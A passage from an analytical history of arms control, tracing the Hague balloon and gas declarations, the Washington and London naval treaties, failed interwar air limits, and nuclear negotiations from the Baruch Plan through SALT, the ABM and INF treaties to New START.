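The balloon ban expired on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Hull gives July 1904, counting from the signing rather than the first ratifications. Russia and Japan, both parties to the declaration, had been at war since February 1904. Neither had an aircraft capable of useful bombing, so the ban took no useful weapon from them.

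By the second Hague conference in 1907, airships worked. Delegates heard about a German airship that flew at thirty miles an hour and about France's *La Patrie*, which had carried the prime minister and war minister around Paris for two hours. Belgium proposed banning aerial bombing for another five years. Britain suggested that the ban instead last until the end of a third peace conference, which delegates expected in about seven years. The conference accepted this change and adopted the ban by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions.

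France led the opposition. Its delegate Louis Renault repeated Crozier's 1899 arguments against a permanent ban, and his delegation opposed any special restriction on air warfare. Germany had voted for the ban in the subcommission on condition that everyone else did, and Hull thinks French opposition probably led Germany to change its vote to no. Japan abstained, saying it saw little use in binding itself toward some powers while it had to keep preparing against the others.

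The powers' positions had changed considerably in eight years, as shown by comparing the parties to the 1899 ban with those in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*.

| Power | Ban of 1899 | Vote in 1907 | Ban of 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Ratified | Against | Did not sign |
| Germany | Ratified | Against | Did not sign |
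| Russia | Ratified | Against | Did not sign |
| Italy | Ratified | For | Did not sign |
| Japan | Ratified | Abstained | Did not sign |
| Austria-Hungary | Ratified | For | Signed but did not ratify |
| Britain | Not listed as a party | For | Ratified |
| United States | Signed | For | Ratified |

These positions closely matched each state's air power. The Lieber Institute describes France as the leading air power of the time, Germany as having a significant airship fleet and Russia as expanding quickly, while Britain and the United States had hardly any military aircraft. A legal note reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* also attributes the great powers' new reluctance to advances in flight. Once governments could tell who was ahead, only the states with most to fear from bombing stayed in the declaration.

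The temporary ban of 1899 therefore achieved little. It did not slow the development of airships, because it did not restrict building them, and it lapsed without any government having to renounce it. It gave delegates a reason to return to the question when they knew more, as Crozier had wanted, but what they had learned by then made agreement harder. If the ban had lasted ten years, as Gilinsky wanted, it would still have bound France and Germany during the second conference. They would have had to give notice to leave, and one of them might have hesitated to do so.

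A different part of the 1907 negotiations produced a more lasting rule. Italy had proposed to allow bombing only from steerable balloons with military crews, which would have turned Crozier's distinction between accurate and inaccurate craft into law. The vote was 21 to 8 in favour, with 14 abstentions, according to an August 1907 press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. But Italy later withdrew the proposal and accepted a French alternative. This added the words "by whatever means" to the existing ban on attacking undefended towns in the regulations on land warfare, so that the ban covered attacks from the air. The air powers could accept this rule because it left them free to bomb troops and defended places.

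### From Tripoli to Ypres

In March 1912, during the war between Italy and Turkey that began in 1911, a newspaper reported that an Italian airship had dropped a bomb in a street in Zanzour, near Tripoli, killing four civilians and wounding ten. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, a comment in an American law journal, examined the law without vouching for the report. Turkey had signed the 1907 declaration but Italy had not, so the declaration bound neither country. But both had signed the regulations on land warfare, which forbade attacks on undefended towns and required armies to spare hospitals, religious buildings and historic monuments as far as possible in sieges and bombardments.

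The balloon declaration was just as ineffective in the First World War because Germany, France and Russia had not joined it. German airships were bombing London by 1915. The declaration is still formally in force because it was to last until the end of a third Hague conference, which never met.

The gas declaration had much wider support, and Germany, France and Britain had all accepted it. Roos (2021) recounts that after early French and German attempts with tear gas and other irritants, Germany carried out the first successful gas attack at Ypres on 22 April 1915. German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. The declaration covered only gas delivered by projectiles, so on a literal reading Germany had not broken it, though the attack was plainly what it was meant to prevent. Six days later Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, accused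 Germany in the House of Lords of breaking the declaration, according to a newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Britain and France soon used gas themselves. The United States was still not a party to the declaration when it entered the war in April 1917, and under the declaration's own terms its entry meant the ban no longer bound anyone.

By 1918 armies had the practical experience of gas that Mahan had said was needed before a vote, but the argument for waiting continued. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, later advocates of gas extended Mahan's argument. They said that the wartime methods of spreading gas had been crude, and that stronger agents such as lewisite, a blistering compound of arsenic, had not reached the front in time to be tested in combat.

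## Naval and air limits between the world wars, 1921–1936

Governments at The Hague had argued about weapons that barely existed, but the Washington conference, which opened on 12 November 1921, dealt with battleships, which they knew well. The United States, Britain and Japan all had new battleships under construction or planned, and within three months they agreed with France and Italy to scrap ships and limit their battle fleets. The conference set no limit on aircraft, whose military future was still uncertain. This contrast seems to be good evidence that uncertainty prevents agreement, though aircraft also differed from battleships in having civilian uses.

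### The battleship treaty of 1922

The five powers signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) on 6 February 1922. It defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches, which in practice meant battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could eventually have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches.

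The United States agreed to scrap 15 older ships immediately, as well as 13 unfinished ones. Japan gave up six unfinished ships and eight planned ones, and Britain gave up four that it was building or planning. Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, wrote in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the American government had already spent $332 million on its unfinished ships, which he counted as fifteen. Apart from two ships each for Britain and the United States, and some replacements for France and Italy from 1927, none of the five countries could start a new capital ship until 1931.

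Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, thought mutual limits could work in Japan's favour because the Americans would have to reduce a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In return, Britain and the United States also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, and Japan promised the same for some of its own. Compensation of this kind can persuade a state to accept a lower limit than its rivals, and it did not require anyone to strengthen a rival's navy.

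The treaty would last until 31 December 1936, and then continue unless a party had given two years' notice. Notice from one party would end it for all five, so no state would remain bound while a rival built freely. Any party could call a conference if it thought changed circumstances had materially affected its naval security. The United States also had to arrange a conference soon after August 1931, eight years after the treaty took effect, "in view of possible technical and scientific developments".

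The Washington limits stayed in force unless a government ended them, whereas Captain Crozier's balloon ban of 1899 lapsed unless governments renewed it. A review conference could change the Washington terms only by mutual agreement. A state that wanted more ships therefore had to announce that it was leaving and then wait two years.

### The ships left out

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have, and it did not restrict destroyers or submarines. The United States had proposed fixed ratios for these ships too. As Salmond recounts, Britain wanted to abolish submarines altogether, and when that failed it refused any limit on the cruisers, destroyers and other craft that hunted them. British delegates said that Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels during the war to deal with an average of only nine or ten German submarines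 operating near its coasts at any one time. France also objected, declaring when it ratified the treaty that the battleship ratios did not reflect the powers' relative maritime interests and could not apply to other kinds of ship.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the battleship limits succeeded because each navy could easily watch the others. Construction took years and usually happened in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow it. The British Admiralty saw no need for inspections to check the number of ships or the size of their guns. A French delegate remarked that it was hard to lay a keel and prepare a dockyard "without the world knowing it". Spies might miss a few hundred extra tons on a ship, but the Admiralty expected to detect any large excess.

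The treaty required governments to tell each other when they laid down and completed a new capital ship, and to report its tonnage and main dimensions. Coe and Vaynman write that the treaty contained no provision for cooperative monitoring, which is slightly too strong, since their own definition of such monitoring includes voluntary reports. But the treaty did not provide for dockyard inspections, and the reports probably revealed little that a competent spy could not have learned.

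Being able to count a weapon made a limit feasible, but governments also had to want one. In 1921 the Admiralty expected to hear before long about the construction of "a battleship or a submarine", yet the powers left submarines and other smaller ships unlimited, mainly because they disagreed about how many each of them needed.

Aircraft carriers are a better test of how uncertainty affects arms control, because navies had little experience with them. The treaty allowed 135,000 tons each to Britain and the United States, 81,000 to Japan, and 60,000 each to France and Italy. It classed carriers that existed or were under construction in November 1921 as "experimental" and let their owners replace them at any age. Other carriers could be replaced only after twenty years. The powers could therefore accept a ceiling on a weapon they did not yet understand, provided they could keep improving its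 design. Each power could also convert up to two capital ships into large carriers instead of scrapping them.

### Why aircraft stayed unlimited

Salmond regretted that the conference had not limited aircraft. He warned that their growing power made the future usefulness of the fleets uncertain, so the treaty limited battleships while leaving perhaps the greatest threat to them free to develop. Garner (1924) notes in *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare* that the American delegation told its president a limit on aircraft would be impracticable.

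Civil aviation was the obstacle to limiting air forces. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials ruled out direct limits because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended and military use began. British officials wrote of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation" and thought limits would be easier if the two had developed along different lines. A factory that made commercial aircraft could soon make military ones. Skilled workers posed a similar problem, because France could use conscription to draft trained mechanics into its air force in an emergency without paying to train them in peacetime.

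*Limiting War Weapons*, a December 1921 dispatch in Papers Past, reported the British view that commercial aeroplanes could serve in war but submarines had no peaceful commercial use. Britain could therefore propose abolishing submarines without asking anyone to close a civilian industry.

Rules on use might have avoided the problem, as they had at The Hague. But the conference's aircraft experts reported that five powers could not feasibly write rules for aeroplanes in war, and they preferred to leave the rules to a wider conference (*Air Forces*, Papers Past). The Washington powers then appointed a commission on the law governing new means of warfare. It drafted rules that included a ban on bombing to terrorise civilians, but governments never turned them into a treaty.

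The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, ran into the same difficulty. According to the historian Richard Overy, whom Coe and Vaynman quote, negotiators wanted to be sure that no government was secretly sustaining a military air force and that civilian aircraft would not become bombers once war began. Aerial photographs could help estimate how many warplanes a rival already had, but they could not show much about its reserves or how many more its factories would produce after mobilisation. A limit on existing warplanes would have missed much of the strength that mattered in a long war.

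Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers could have avoided having to separate civilian from military production by banning the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, which would have been much easier to check. The cost to the civilian economy would have been enormous, and they accept that such a deal might not have been viable. The Geneva conference ended in 1934 without limiting any country's air force.

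### Britain hides its weakness

Inspectors could have distinguished military from civil aviation well enough for an agreement. Allied inspectors had already monitored that distinction while supervising German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. Coe and Vaynman report that the French admitted the system had worked, and that France considered inspection essential to any deal on air or land forces. Without it, France could not be sure that Germany remained the weaker power. British officials had also relied on the Versailles inspections, and as these wound down in the 1920s, they worried that they would no longer know whether Germany was complying.

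Britain did not want inspectors at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned ministers that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, called these shortages the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack under the Locarno treaty of 1925, and ministers feared that French inspectors would discover how little the guarantee was worth.

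American officials also expected to lose more from what inspectors learned in the United States than they would gain from inspecting others. They particularly did not want the Japanese to study American defences in the Philippines.

These British papers are good evidence of motive because officials wrote them for ministers rather than for the public. They also add a second reason for secrecy to the transparency–security trade-off. Britain worried about exposing secrets to rivals, but it was also hiding its weakness from a friendly country to keep that country's confidence.

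Coe and Vaynman probably blame Britain too much for the failure of the Geneva disarmament conference when they say that British resistance defeated the interwar attempts at general disarmament. Germany wanted equal treatment, while France wanted inspections to keep Germany inferior, and Hitler's government withdrew from the conference in October 1933. Even if Britain had opened every depot to inspectors, other states would still have had to persuade Germany to accept limits that it was preparing to break.

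### Allowing for states outside the treaty

The naval powers had more success in London in 1930. They agreed to postpone building new battleships until after 1936, with an exception for France and Italy. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on the types of ship whose totals the Washington treaty had not capped. The table compares these figures with those of 1922. The 1930 figures come from *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a transcription on the naval-history website NavWeaps.

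| Maximum tonnage | United States | Britain | Japan | France and Italy (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | No total |
| Other cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | No total |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | No total |
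| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | No total |

Japan got better terms in the London treaty of 1930 than in the Washington treaty of 1922. It was limited to about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, but was allowed 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so that it would not complete the final two until after the London treaty expired.

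Since France and Italy had not accepted these totals, they could build ships that made the limits dangerous for the other three. Under Article 21, a party that believed construction by an outsider had materially affected its security could exceed its totals after telling the other two by how much and why. The other two could then make proportionate increases. Article 21 let the three navies respond to a particular threat and keep the rest of the agreement, whereas the Hague declarations stopped applying altogether once an outsider joined a war.

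The next London treaty needed broader escape clauses because Japan and Italy did not sign it. The United States, France and Britain, with several of its dominions and India, signed on 25 March 1936. The New Zealand Parliament's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) limits the size and guns of individual ships but not total tonnage. If a country outside the treaty authorised or built a battleship, carrier or submarine above those limits, a party could depart from them as far as it thought necessary, after notifying the others and consulting for three months. A separate clause allowed a party to change its yearly building programme if other circumstances changed, but building by another party within the limits did not count as such a change.

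The signatories also agreed to lower the maximum calibre of battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, but only if every Washington power accepted the change by 1 April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit went back to 16. The treaty was due to take effect on 1 January 1937, but ratification ran late. France ratified in June and Australia and Canada in July, according to the UK Parliament's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936).

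The exchange of information survived best. Each government had to announce its building programme every year and give a ship's tonnage, speed, guns and other details at least four months before laying the keel. This could prevent surprises among the three main signatories, but they worried more about other states than about one another.

### Japan's exit and what the treaties achieved

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the Washington treaty in 1936. It would no longer accept a lower ceiling than Britain and the United States, and they would not concede equality. Coe and Vaynman attribute its departure to political change inside Japan. The treaties' monitoring had not failed. Japan followed the withdrawal procedure that all five powers had agreed on, which gave its rivals two years to prepare.

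The right to leave probably made the original treaty easier to accept, because Katō could agree to a smaller fleet in 1922 without committing Japan to it forever. Some of the cuts were also easy to undo. The 1930 agreement removed the battlecruiser *Hiei* from Japan's fighting fleet but allowed Japan to keep it for training, with three of its gun turrets, and Japan later rebuilt it as a battleship.

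On a favourable reading, the treaties delayed a naval race by more than a decade, since the powers abandoned ships they had already paid for and built very few new battleships before the mid-1930s. Another reading is that the treaties moved the race into weapons they did not limit. Cruisers offer some support for this. The 1930 treaty records an American plan for fifteen heavy cruisers totalling 150,000 tons, or 10,000 tons each, so the maximum set in 1922 had become a design target.

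Coe and Vaynman find that the powers spent less on large warships while other kinds of arming continued. This is compatible with the treaties having either delayed the arms race or moved it to other weapons. The case for delay is stronger for battleships. Showing that the treaties moved the race would require knowing how much of the money saved went into other weapons, and how much governments would have spent on those weapons anyway. The three largest navies noticed the problem with cruisers and set totals for them in 1930, but they never did so for aircraft. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the *Repulse*, a battlecruiser that Britain had chosen to keep in 1922.

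## Nuclear weapons, from the Baruch Plan to the end of New START, 1946–2026

In the summer of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them, whereas the naval powers of 1922 had all had battleships to bargain with. The Soviet Union was still working on its first bomb, and the two governments could not agree on who should act first. When they began to limit their nuclear arsenals a quarter of a century later, they mainly limited what satellites could count.

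### Inspection first or disarmament first

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, offered the UN Atomic Energy Commission a plan for giving up the bomb. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines, and send inspectors to look for secret activity. No country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

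Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would work out controls afterwards, and the veto would stay.

Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and show foreigners its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. If Washington had then declared the controls inadequate, the Soviet Union would have given away its secrets and still had no bomb. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have scrapped its bombs before knowing whether the Soviet Union, a closed country, would ever admit inspectors. The Soviet Union risked more, because American scientists would still have known how to build another bomb. But neither government could go first and rely on the other to follow,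 which made this a commitment problem.

The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. A different sequence might not have saved it. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and had little reason to stop. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the American monopoly could last as long as twenty years, so some Americans saw no urgency. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

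In 1959, the Soviet Union suggested exchanging inspection for disarmament in small steps, with the amount of inspection tied to the amount of disarmament. Its proposal to the UN General Assembly, which Coe and Vaynman quote, admitted that a state could use what inspectors learned before disarmament was complete against the country they had inspected. The CIA had examined the same problem in 1951. It expected inspections to teach the United States more about Soviet conditions in general, because Soviet society was so closed, but thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" on atomic research. Small steps reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the inspectors keep what they have learned even if the inspected state abandons the process halfway and rebuilds its weapons.

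### Several warheads on one missile

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) allows one missile to carry several nuclear warheads and aim each at a different target. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses declassified records to trace the American decision to build MIRVs. President Lyndon Johnson approved the programme in January 1965. The United States stopped adding intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1967, when it had 1,054, and MIRVs were a cheap way to double or triple the warheads on them. MIRVs could also overwhelm an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, such as the one the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, with more warheads than it had interceptors.

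MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have ten missiles in silos. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile for each one it destroys. If every missile has three warheads that never miss, the attacker can destroy all ten enemy missiles with four of its own and still have six left. Real warheads do miss, but the advantage of striking first grows as they become more accurate.

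The chance to ban MIRVs would not last long. Each side could use its own satellites and radar to check a ban on flight tests. But once a country had tested enough to trust the system, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several. Waiting would therefore make a ban harder to verify and to negotiate.

The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 it had carried out seven tests, with another 21 planned for the following year, and it finished the series in the summer of 1970. The first missiles with MIRVs entered service at about the same time, somewhat earlier than Kieninger's date of 1971–72.

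Several Americans tried to stop the programme while a ban was still easy to check. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged President Nixon to propose an immediate pause in testing. Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), wanted to freeze both sides' missiles and ban MIRVs and ABM systems together. He called this "Stop Where We Are", but Nixon did not let him propose it to the Soviet Union.

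### The two offers of 1970

When the talks resumed in April 1970, Nixon had to offer something because the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging an immediate halt to the deployment of new strategic weapons. Each side then proposed a MIRV ban that the other could not accept.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
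| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American offer would have stopped the Soviet Union from ever testing a MIRV, when the United States had nearly finished its own tests. The United States could also have kept making and storing MIRVs, ready to install if the treaty broke down. A member of the American delegation recalled in a WGBH interview that the delegates asked to add a ban on production and Washington refused.

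The demand for inspectors made a Soviet refusal even more certain. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger, his national security adviser, included it for that reason. The State Department, Smith's agency and Kissinger's own scientific advisers all believed that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. The demand had some basis, since a declassified American paper held by the National Security Archive found that nobody could adequately verify a ban on deployment alone without highly intrusive visits. But the paper also said such visits would almost certainly not be negotiable and recommended relying on a related ban that could be monitored. The American offer already included a ban of this kind, on flight tests.

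The Soviet offer would have let Soviet engineers catch up, while removing the only restriction that the United States could easily check. American briefing notes prepared for the treaty's presentation, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), blamed these terms. It is much less clear whether Moscow also meant its offer to fail, since it may have been an opening bid from the side that was behind. Senior Soviet officials told the delegate in the WGBH interview that they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even with the Americans ahead. Kissinger disagreed, but the White House never let the delegation find out whether Moscow would accept one.

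### How long the American lead lasted

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements, the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based and submarine-based missiles for five years while the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 ICBMs and the United States with 1,054, and did not limit warheads.

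These terms suited the United States as long as it alone had MIRVs. According to the briefing notes, it had no other offensive missile programme under way, so the freeze held back only Soviet construction. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, calculated that the permitted missiles gave the United States about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet Union 3,700. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement had confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. He expected the United States to keep its lead in warheads throughout the agreement's five years, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

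The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more. In March 1973 Kissinger had told the new head of the American delegation that, without limits on Soviet MIRVs, "we are going to have an unbelievable strategic problem". That May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles until the Interim Agreement expired, while the United States kept the MIRVs it already had. Kissinger privately called this position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", and Brezhnev flatly refused.

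In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on an outline that let each side put MIRVs on up to 1,320 launchers, a limit high enough to leave both programmes largely intact. A few weeks later Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

Despite his regret, the Soviet MIRVs may have been less dangerous than Americans feared. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argued in 2008 that Soviet missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to threaten American silos in the way intelligence estimates had suggested. But the United States lost the advantage for which it had refused a ban, and it worried about the result for the rest of the Cold War.

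### Uncertainty or expected advantage

Brooke proposed a short pause, which Nixon should at least have considered if uncertainty was his reason for refusing a ban. Kissinger advised him against it because it "would tie your hand on strategic arms questions". Fear of cheating doesn't convincingly explain the refusal either, since tests were hard to hide, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff did object that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary.

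Officials also had a good forecast. In 1969 Smith's agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles. With 400 of these missiles, it would have 3,200 warheads, about three for every American ICBM. The forecast was several years too slow but right about the direction. Two of Kissinger's own staff found the case for a freeze attractive.

The one real uncertainty was how good Soviet missile defences would become. MIRVs were insurance against those defences, and some officials disliked the idea of a treaty limiting them because it would have made MIRVs less necessary. In July 1970 the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, who already wanted MIRVs, wrote that they would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviet Union kept an ABM system around Moscow.

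The evidence suggests that the motive was expected advantage. Nixon wanted to recover some of the superiority the United States had enjoyed during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he and Kissinger thought technology could provide it. They were unsure how long the lead would last but acted on the more hopeful estimate. They also wrongly assumed that a ban would still be available later, although John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, had warned Nixon in June 1970 that it probably would not be.

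The case is weaker as evidence that the two sides missed a deal. The Soviet delegation did not raise MIRVs during the exploratory talks of 1969, and Kieninger acknowledges that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's freeze.

### Counting launchers from space

The launcher freeze of 1972 resembled a failed American proposal from 1964 to freeze both sides' long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. American officials also had doubts, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads and the decoys that helped them get past defences, but they thought they could not check the freeze without inspections.

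Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to satellites. By the early 1970s each side could count the other's silos and submarines from orbit, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections. Satellites could detect launchers much more reliably than missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers instead. (Coe and Vaynman's appendix misdates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II.)

Better monitoring clearly helped. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, but by 1972 they worked better and officials trusted them more. The balance of forces had also shifted. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead, which Coe and Vaynman mention as another Soviet objection. When Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, to begin talks in 1967, Kosygin kept changing the subject. Kieninger explains that Soviet leaders wanted parity before they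 negotiated, and they had it by 1972. Comparing 1964 with 1972 therefore cannot show which change mattered more, and an agreement may have needed both.

Limiting only what satellites could count also left a large gap, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside them. Both sides spent the 1970s adding warheads. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", as the Washington treaty had arguably done with cruisers.

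The Interim Agreement's short term did not solve this problem. The agreement was to last five years, compared with an initial 25 for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that negotiators could soon replace it with something better. They had not finished the replacement when it expired in October 1977, and both governments said they would continue to observe it. By then each had too many MIRVs in service to give them up easily.

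### The ABM Treaty and weapons nobody had built

The ABM Treaty dealt with new technology in the opposite way from the Interim Agreement, which permitted a new kind of warhead unless the parties agreed to restrict it. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBMs, with 100 interceptors at each. It forbade everything else unless the parties agreed to change the treaty. A 1974 protocol reduced the two sites to one.

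Article II of the ABM Treaty defined an ABM system by its purpose, countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and described it as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying systems that were based at sea, in the air or in space, or that were mobile on land. A ban on development is difficult to check because much of the work happens indoors. Smith told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development would apply only once a prototype left the laboratory for field testing, where the other side could observe it.

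Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, covered defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. If either side created one that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two governments would discuss specific limits on it and adopt them by amending the treaty. Neither could deploy it until they did. A Standing Consultative Commission met regularly to discuss compliance and possible changes. The parties agreed to review the treaty every five years, and either could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

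The ABM Treaty did not require much sacrifice at first. Like the states that gave up bombing from balloons in 1899, both powers were restricting something that did not yet work well. Congress had come within one vote of stopping the American system in 1969, and Kissinger's scientific advisers judged a complete ABM ban to be the cheapest and most stable option. The Soviet Union had also wanted limits on defences early on. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* records that in December 1970 it formally proposed an ABM agreement separate from any limits on offensive weapons. The United States completed one ABM site, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

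The restrictions became a greater obstacle for the United States in 1983, when President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence research programme that included space-based weapons. In October 1985 his administration announced a new interpretation of the treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article V covered only the kinds of component that existed in 1972. On this reading, the United States could develop and test space-based lasers and would have to consult the Soviet Union only before deploying them.

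Smith and most of the other American negotiators rejected this interpretation, and so did the Soviet government. They pointed to the word "currently" in the definition, which implied that the definition also covered later components. They took the statement on other physical principles to apply to fixed systems on land, which the parties could develop and test but not deploy. This older reading gives the statement a purpose, because Article V did not mention fixed land-based systems. That weakens Sofaer's best argument, which was that the statement would hardly have been necessary if the treaty already covered future technology.

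Secretary of State George Shultz soon said that the United States considered the new interpretation justified but would keep its programme within the old one. Congress then withheld money for tests that would have exceeded the old interpretation, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. The wording had therefore been fairly effective at restraining a government that wanted to escape it, though Congress had to help enforce it. The restraint was also easier to maintain because nobody was close to building a working laser defence.

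In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, arguing that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. The loss of limits on missile defences had thus ended another chance to limit MIRVs, which SALT I had left unrestricted thirty years earlier.

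### Inspections that both sides could tolerate

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20's launcher could move at night, so verifying any limit on the missile would require inspectors. In talks that collapsed in 1983, the United States demanded access to almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would discover the weaknesses of weapons the treaty did not cover.

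The American government could not have accepted its own inspection demand, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology and advanced radar. The CIA at one point advised giving up on-site inspections altogether. Officials nicknamed the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because in principle it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. The United States had used much the same tactic in its 1970 MIRV offer.

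After talks resumed in 1985, American negotiators proposed continuously monitoring one missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory also made the SS-25, a permitted missile that resembled the banned SS-20. American engineers therefore developed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage of a missile inside its canister and reveal little else. Inspectors also took neutron measurements in the field. Some cheating would still be possible, but both governments judged that they would detect enough of it.

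Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they were protecting by refusing inspections. At a Politburo discussion of conventional-force inspections in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would find his divisions in Europe weak and disorganised and "see all that shame". The civilians overruled him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that opposition to inspections had mainly been meant to hide such weaknesses. British ministers in the 1930s had wanted to hide theirs because they believed exposure would undermine their guarantee to France, whereas Shevardnadze and his colleagues thought it would only embarrass the army.

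In December 1987 the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This pair of cases supports Coe and Vaynman's argument better than the freeze and SALT I do, because arguments over inspection continued after the negotiators had settled the other main terms. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, also wanted to end the arms race for economic and political reasons, and at one stage he proposed more intrusive inspections than the United States was willing to accept. A scanner made an agreement safer for two governments that already wanted one, but it cannot explain Gorbachev's position.

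The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001, after the two sides had destroyed the missiles it banned. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build missiles that the United States could not.

### New START expires

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried, so the treaty could limit warheads, which SALT I had left out. New START was to last ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the parties used in 2021.

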